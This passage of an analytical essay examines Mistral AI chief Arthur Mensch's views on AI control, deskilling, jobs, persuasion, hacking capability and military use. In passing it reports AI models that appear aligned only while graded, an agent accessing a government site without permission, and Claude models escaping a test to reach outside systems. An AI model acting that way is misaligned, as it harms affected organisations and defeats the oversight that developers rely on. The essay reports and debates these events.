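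In a clip of the hearing, *The hearing of the head of Mistral AI goes off the rails* (2026), Mensch is asked whether society has agreed that AI should write press articles in place of people. That choice is also collective, and giving every newspaper its own model lets each editor decide without giving the public a way to decide together.

### If the systems themselves are hard to control

Users can choose a model's values only if somebody can make the model follow them reliably. Mensch himself thought this was difficult. He told Gil that controlling and evaluating what models say was the most important problem to work on, and he told Unsupervised Learning that the randomness in models' output makes it hard to build safe products. If Christiano is right, making a model follow chosen values gets harder as models become more capable, because a model can learn to appear to have those values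 when somebody is grading it.

Openness can change who gives a system its instructions, but the system may still not follow them. A French ministry that owns its model would have the same problem as Google. Spreading control might help, since more researchers could study the models and one company's mistake would be less likely to affect everybody. But many more organisations would then have to make sure their systems follow instructions, including some with no safety staff.

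On Unsupervised Learning, Mensch argued that regulating applications, as he preferred, would also make models more controllable. Companies under pressure to show that their products work safely would demand models that are easier to control, putting what he called "second order pressure" on the developers. This should work when a fault hurts the customer. A bank whose chatbot invents interest rates will complain or switch suppliers. It works much less well when the harm falls on outsiders, or when a model behaves well in every test the bank can think of. It also does nothing about a dangerous model that a developer is still testing internally, before any customer has seen it.

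If governments let only a few closely supervised companies train the most powerful models, they would have fewer systems to watch, but they would also create the oligopoly that Mensch rightly warned the senators about. A government could instead make every developer of very capable models, open or closed, pass the same tests of control. It would need some way to decide which models to test, and the EU AI Act relies partly on the amount of computation used in training. Mensch called thresholds of that kind an "ill-directed burden" and said big companies could send "an army of lawyers" to influence whoever sets the standards.

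## VivaTech 2025 and later remarks on which risks are real

In April 2024, Mensch said AI's biggest risk was to jobs. But at VivaTech in June 2025, he told The Times of London that the biggest risk was "deskilling", the loss of human skill and judgment through reliance on AI. Business Insider's *Mistral AI CEO says AI's biggest threat is people getting lazy* (2025) adds that he thought warnings about white-collar jobs were overblown.

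The best-known of those warnings came from Dario Amodei. Fortune (2025) reports that he told Axios AI could wipe out roughly half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and urged lawmakers to prepare.

### Can people keep their skills?

Mensch thought deskilling was avoidable. He argued that people keep learning when they check and criticise a model's output, so a well-designed product should keep them doing both. A year later he sounded less sure that this was easy. He told the Assemblée nationale that people tend to be a bit lazy, and that the more the machine does for them, the less they think. He said Mistral had about ten designers working on the problem, partly by making sure that a summary gives its reader enough information to decide.

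The best-known evidence of skill loss among professionals comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without the software before and after doctors had got used to having it. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. But the doctors had stayed active while using the software, since they still steered the camera and made the diagnosis themselves. If the software did cause the drop, staying active is not enough, and people have to keep practising the particular skill that the machine has taken over,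 in this case looking for growths.

Two randomised experiments give Mensch more support. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Those who practised with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse on a later exam, taken without it, than those who practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those without, and weren't significantly faster. Assistant users who asked for explanations did much better than those who handed over the work, though the more curious programmers might have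 learned more anyway.

Design matters, as Mensch said, but customers mostly pay for speed, and a tool that withholds answers is slower. He told the deputies that his engineers had gone from craftsmen to managers who give orders to agents. He had enjoyed the craft himself. People who learned it by hand can probably judge an agent's work for some years, but it is less clear where their successors will learn to do so.

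### Jobs, and the ten per cent

On jobs, the evidence available around the time of the VivaTech interview mostly supported him. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official records. It ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 1% two years after ChatGPT's release.

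Averages can hide job losses among beginners, the group Amodei was talking about. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), published two months after the interview, used the records of a large American payroll company. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs, while employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady. That decline is much smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level jobs that Amodei warned of. But his period runs until 2030, and both studies describe a time before agents could work alone for long. Mensch told the deputies that handing an agent a task for a whole day had been possible for only six months.

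Mensch had earlier told a newspaper that the warnings were overblown, but by May 2026 he was worried himself. He told the same hearing that some occupations were almost disappearing, that unemployment might rise in some fields, and that value was moving from labour to capital, most of it outside Europe. He said this, together with competition for electricity and a growing trade deficit, made the situation "fairly explosive". He qualified this slightly, speaking of job destruction "or at least" very rapid changes in employment, and he thought people adapted quickly.

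He reasoned from Mistral's own spending on AI, which equaled 10% of its payroll, and he expected all of Europe to reach that level in three to four years. He said customers generally buy a technology only if it costs no more than half of the value it creates, so spending 10% of payroll implies a productivity gain of about 20%. He did not expect all of that gain to become growth. A company with that gain would need about a sixth fewer hours of work if it sold no more than before. Mistral said its own productivity had doubled in six months, which would halve the hours it needed if its sales stayed the same.

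The forecast is shaky, though. Mensch acknowledged that a software company can adopt agents far more easily than a steelworks, and his company, which sells AI, would benefit if everyone spent 10% of payroll on it. His figures are also inconsistent. He put the European total at about 1 trillion a year, then said that the data centres needed to supply it would bring in about 8 trillion. In *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?*, three weeks later, he put all European wages at about 9 trillion, which fits the first figure but means the second is far too high. He also extended the period to five years and added a "maybe". The direction may well be right, but the numbers are too unreliable to base long-term plans on.

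### "Distraction tactics"

Between those two statements on jobs, Mensch also warned about the influence of AI systems. In January 2026 he told students at the École polytechnique that Google had established a 95% monopoly on how people find information, and that AI systems would have far more influence because everyone empathises with them. A month later, at the AI summit in New Delhi, he made this danger his main answer to his American rivals' warnings.

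OpenAI's Sam Altman had just proposed an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published a long essay on the dangers of advanced systems, including their use to make biological weapons. "These are mostly distraction tactics," Mensch told Le Monde and the radio station France Inter on 20 February, according to Le Monde's *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. He said the real risk in the near future was massive influence on how people think and vote. The tools capable of it, he said, belonged to the same people who talked about extreme risks, which he called "still science fiction".

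Experiments partly support his worry about persuasion. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. Likely Trump voters who talked to a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. But the participants were there to discuss the election, whereas Mensch feared an assistant that millions consult for other reasons and that subtly favours one side.

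Jakesch and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing that in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant's opinion influenced both the posts and what its users said in a survey afterwards. The survey came soon after the writing, so the effect may fade, and people probably hold firmer views on how to vote than on social media. Even a small shift could matter in a close election if a dominant assistant pushed everybody the same way. But Mensch feared that assistants might become "thought control instruments", a term much too strong for anything these experiments found.

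Openness, his usual remedy, addresses only part of this. When people can choose among assistants, it is harder for one company to sway a whole country's opinions, but a campaign can still download a model and train it to argue its case.

Calling the risks a "distraction" questions the motive for raising them but leaves open whether they are real. The word also covers very different risks. A takeover by AI is far more speculative than a person using a chatbot to help make a pathogen, and calling both science fiction lets Mensch avoid discussing the second. It also makes little sense to ask for international inspectors in order to avoid scrutiny, unless the rules would mostly hurt smaller rivals. Mensch gave that explanation in June, when franceinfo reported his view that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation simply to stop competitors from catching up.

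He has a point about empty talk. *La dernière invention ?*, a newsletter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, observed the same month that the two most advanced companies were in effect saying they might have to interrupt their work, yet were carrying on with it. But CeSIA drew the opposite conclusion from his, noting that leading researchers had long wanted such vague intentions turned into formal obligations, which would also test the companies' sincerity.

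Many of the people who worry about AI have no model to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, expects an AI "Chernobyl" this year or next, such as a huge failure of electricity or banking. Loupia (2026), in *Et si le monde se portait mieux sans IA ?*, reports that he wants models checked before release. Mensch also has disinterested support. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at a French public research institute, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term" and that such talk does harm when it dominates the discussion. Neither man's view can be dismissed as commercially motivated, so the debate has to be about what the systems can do.

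### Mythos and the marketing of fear

Hacking is one of the few feared AI abilities that researchers can measure fairly directly. At the May hearing, the deputy Philippe Latombe asked Mensch whether Anthropic's model Mythos was as powerful as people said. Mensch replied that one of his American competitors was very good at "the marketing of fear". He didn't name the company, but given the question, he almost certainly meant Anthropic. He said that models' ability to find and exploit flaws had been rising linearly and predictably for six months at every laboratory, and that another American company and some Chinese ones had models that did exactly the same as Mythos.

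Mensch's claim that Mistral's models could find the same flaws as Mythos is hard to assess, because finding a flaw that someone has already published is easier than finding it first. Pointing a model at the right file can make the search much easier. Mensch gave the deputies no test results. Weeks later he wrote that "we do not yet own the best language models", The Next Web reported, though he said Mistral kept reducing the gap. A model that is weaker overall could still match Mythos at this task, but Mensch would need to provide evidence that Mistral's models do.

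Finding flaws is also only part of an attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into whole simulated company networks. In April 2026, a month before the hearing, Mythos Preview became the first model to succeed on the institute's small, weakly defended network. Nobody was responding to the intrusion, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company. But it suggests that Anthropic had a lead, though perhaps a short one, when Mensch told the deputies that every laboratory was improving at the same time.

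Whole attacks may not follow the "linear" path that Mensch described, either. Steady progress on single steps can produce a sudden jump in completed attacks, which may surprise a defender who tracks only the single steps. For example, an attack might take twenty steps and fail if any of them fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would succeed in about 12% of such attacks, and one that gets each right 99% of the time would succeed in about 82%.

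His two complaints are also in tension. If Anthropic was exaggerating, there was less to fear, but if everybody's models could do the same, including ones that anyone can download, there was more to fear than Anthropic's customers had been told. The danger would be real even if it was forecastable. Mensch concluded instead that France needed its own supplier. He said it was unthinkable for Mythos to scan the French army's code, because the dependency would be impossible to undo. By June, Mistral was developing its own cybersecurity products, so alarm about hacking was good for its business too.

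### Military use

Latombe also asked about ethical limits, mentioning Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department. Mensch answered that Mistral leaves the important decisions to people, but claims no say in how the French armed forces ultimately use its products. He argued that an elected government, not a company, has the legitimacy to set those limits, and that Mistral's duty is to explain how reliable its tools are. He was blunter later that month in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used by defence* (2026): "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business." Defence accounted for 10 to 15% of the company's revenue.

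This is a respectable position, and many people would rather have parliament than a chief executive decide what an army may do. But a company that declines to supply something doesn't overrule a government, which can buy elsewhere or build its own. Mistral also sells to allied governments, which have different voters and laws from France's, so it still has to choose its customers.

Mensch defended military AI as necessary for deterrence. He told the deputies that Russia uses AI in drones on a massive scale and that an army without AI-driven countermeasures will not deter it. He made a similar argument after Pope Leo criticised military AI that month. RTÉ's *Mistral CEO rejects Pope Leo's AI criticism* reports his view that Europe needed its own tools to deter rivals that use the technology.

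Mensch's deterrence argument is plausible, but it is in tension with what he had said minutes earlier about lazy humans. He called AI in autonomous systems indispensable. Even where a soldier has to approve each strike, someone who has seen a system be right two hundred times may not check the next one carefully. Mensch hired designers for office software because he worried about this kind of inattention, and that worry applies much more strongly to weapons.

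### "Negligence"

By September 2026 Mensch was talking about a risk he had mostly left to others, that AI systems might act in ways nobody intended. In May he had briefly raised it with the deputies, telling them that safety becomes a real issue once models take irreversible actions, such as running code or operating a supply chain. On 29 September he told CNBC that agents with many tools can "go and do things that you do not expect", and that companies need systems to contain them. Mistral supplies its customers with monitoring for this purpose. But he also said that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", according to Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026), which reproduces much of CNBC's report.

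There were many recent examples of negligence. Constantin lists events from the preceding weeks: an OpenAI agent had accessed an Australian government website without permission; an Anthropic researcher had resigned, saying that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives"; and Amodei had urged companies to slow down. The day before the interview, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet the company's safety standards. In July, Anthropic had described three cases in which its Claude models reached the internet during a test and accessed other organisations' real systems.

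Mensch regards these as engineering failures, in which someone gave an agent too much access and monitored it too little. In his view, the fix is better containment, which does not require anyone to stop building AI. Officials in Washington were also suspicious of the calls to slow down. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told technology companies to stop pretending that their motives were "purely altruistic".

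However, "cover" is an odd word for it. The public knows about the three Claude cases because Anthropic described them, and people who want to slow AI development use them as some of their main evidence. Cancelling a finished model, as OpenAI did, also costs money.

Those who favour slowing down can accept nearly everything Mensch said about negligence. The companies that let their agents escape have far more money and safety staff than most of the businesses now buying agents. If they cannot reliably contain a model during their own tests, it is optimistic to expect a bank or a port authority to do so with a monitoring product. Each new generation is also better at getting around barriers, so last year's containment may not hold this year's model. Regulators don't usually let an airline that has neglected maintenance keep flying while it improves. Slowing down would similarly give engineers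 time to check whether their containment works before the next model arrives.

Mensch reasonably objects that a general pause would freeze the market with the Americans ahead. CNBC reported that Mistral had no plans to slow down, and Mensch called the American lead "not extremely large", saying that his next model would narrow it "very significantly". Mistral had just raised €3 billion, in a round led by Samsung, to help narrow that lead. But a limit that applied only above a certain level of capability would hold back the leaders first and let Mistral keep catching up. It would apply to Mistral only once its models were as capable as the ones that had escaped, and by then Mistral would have the same containment problem as its rivals.
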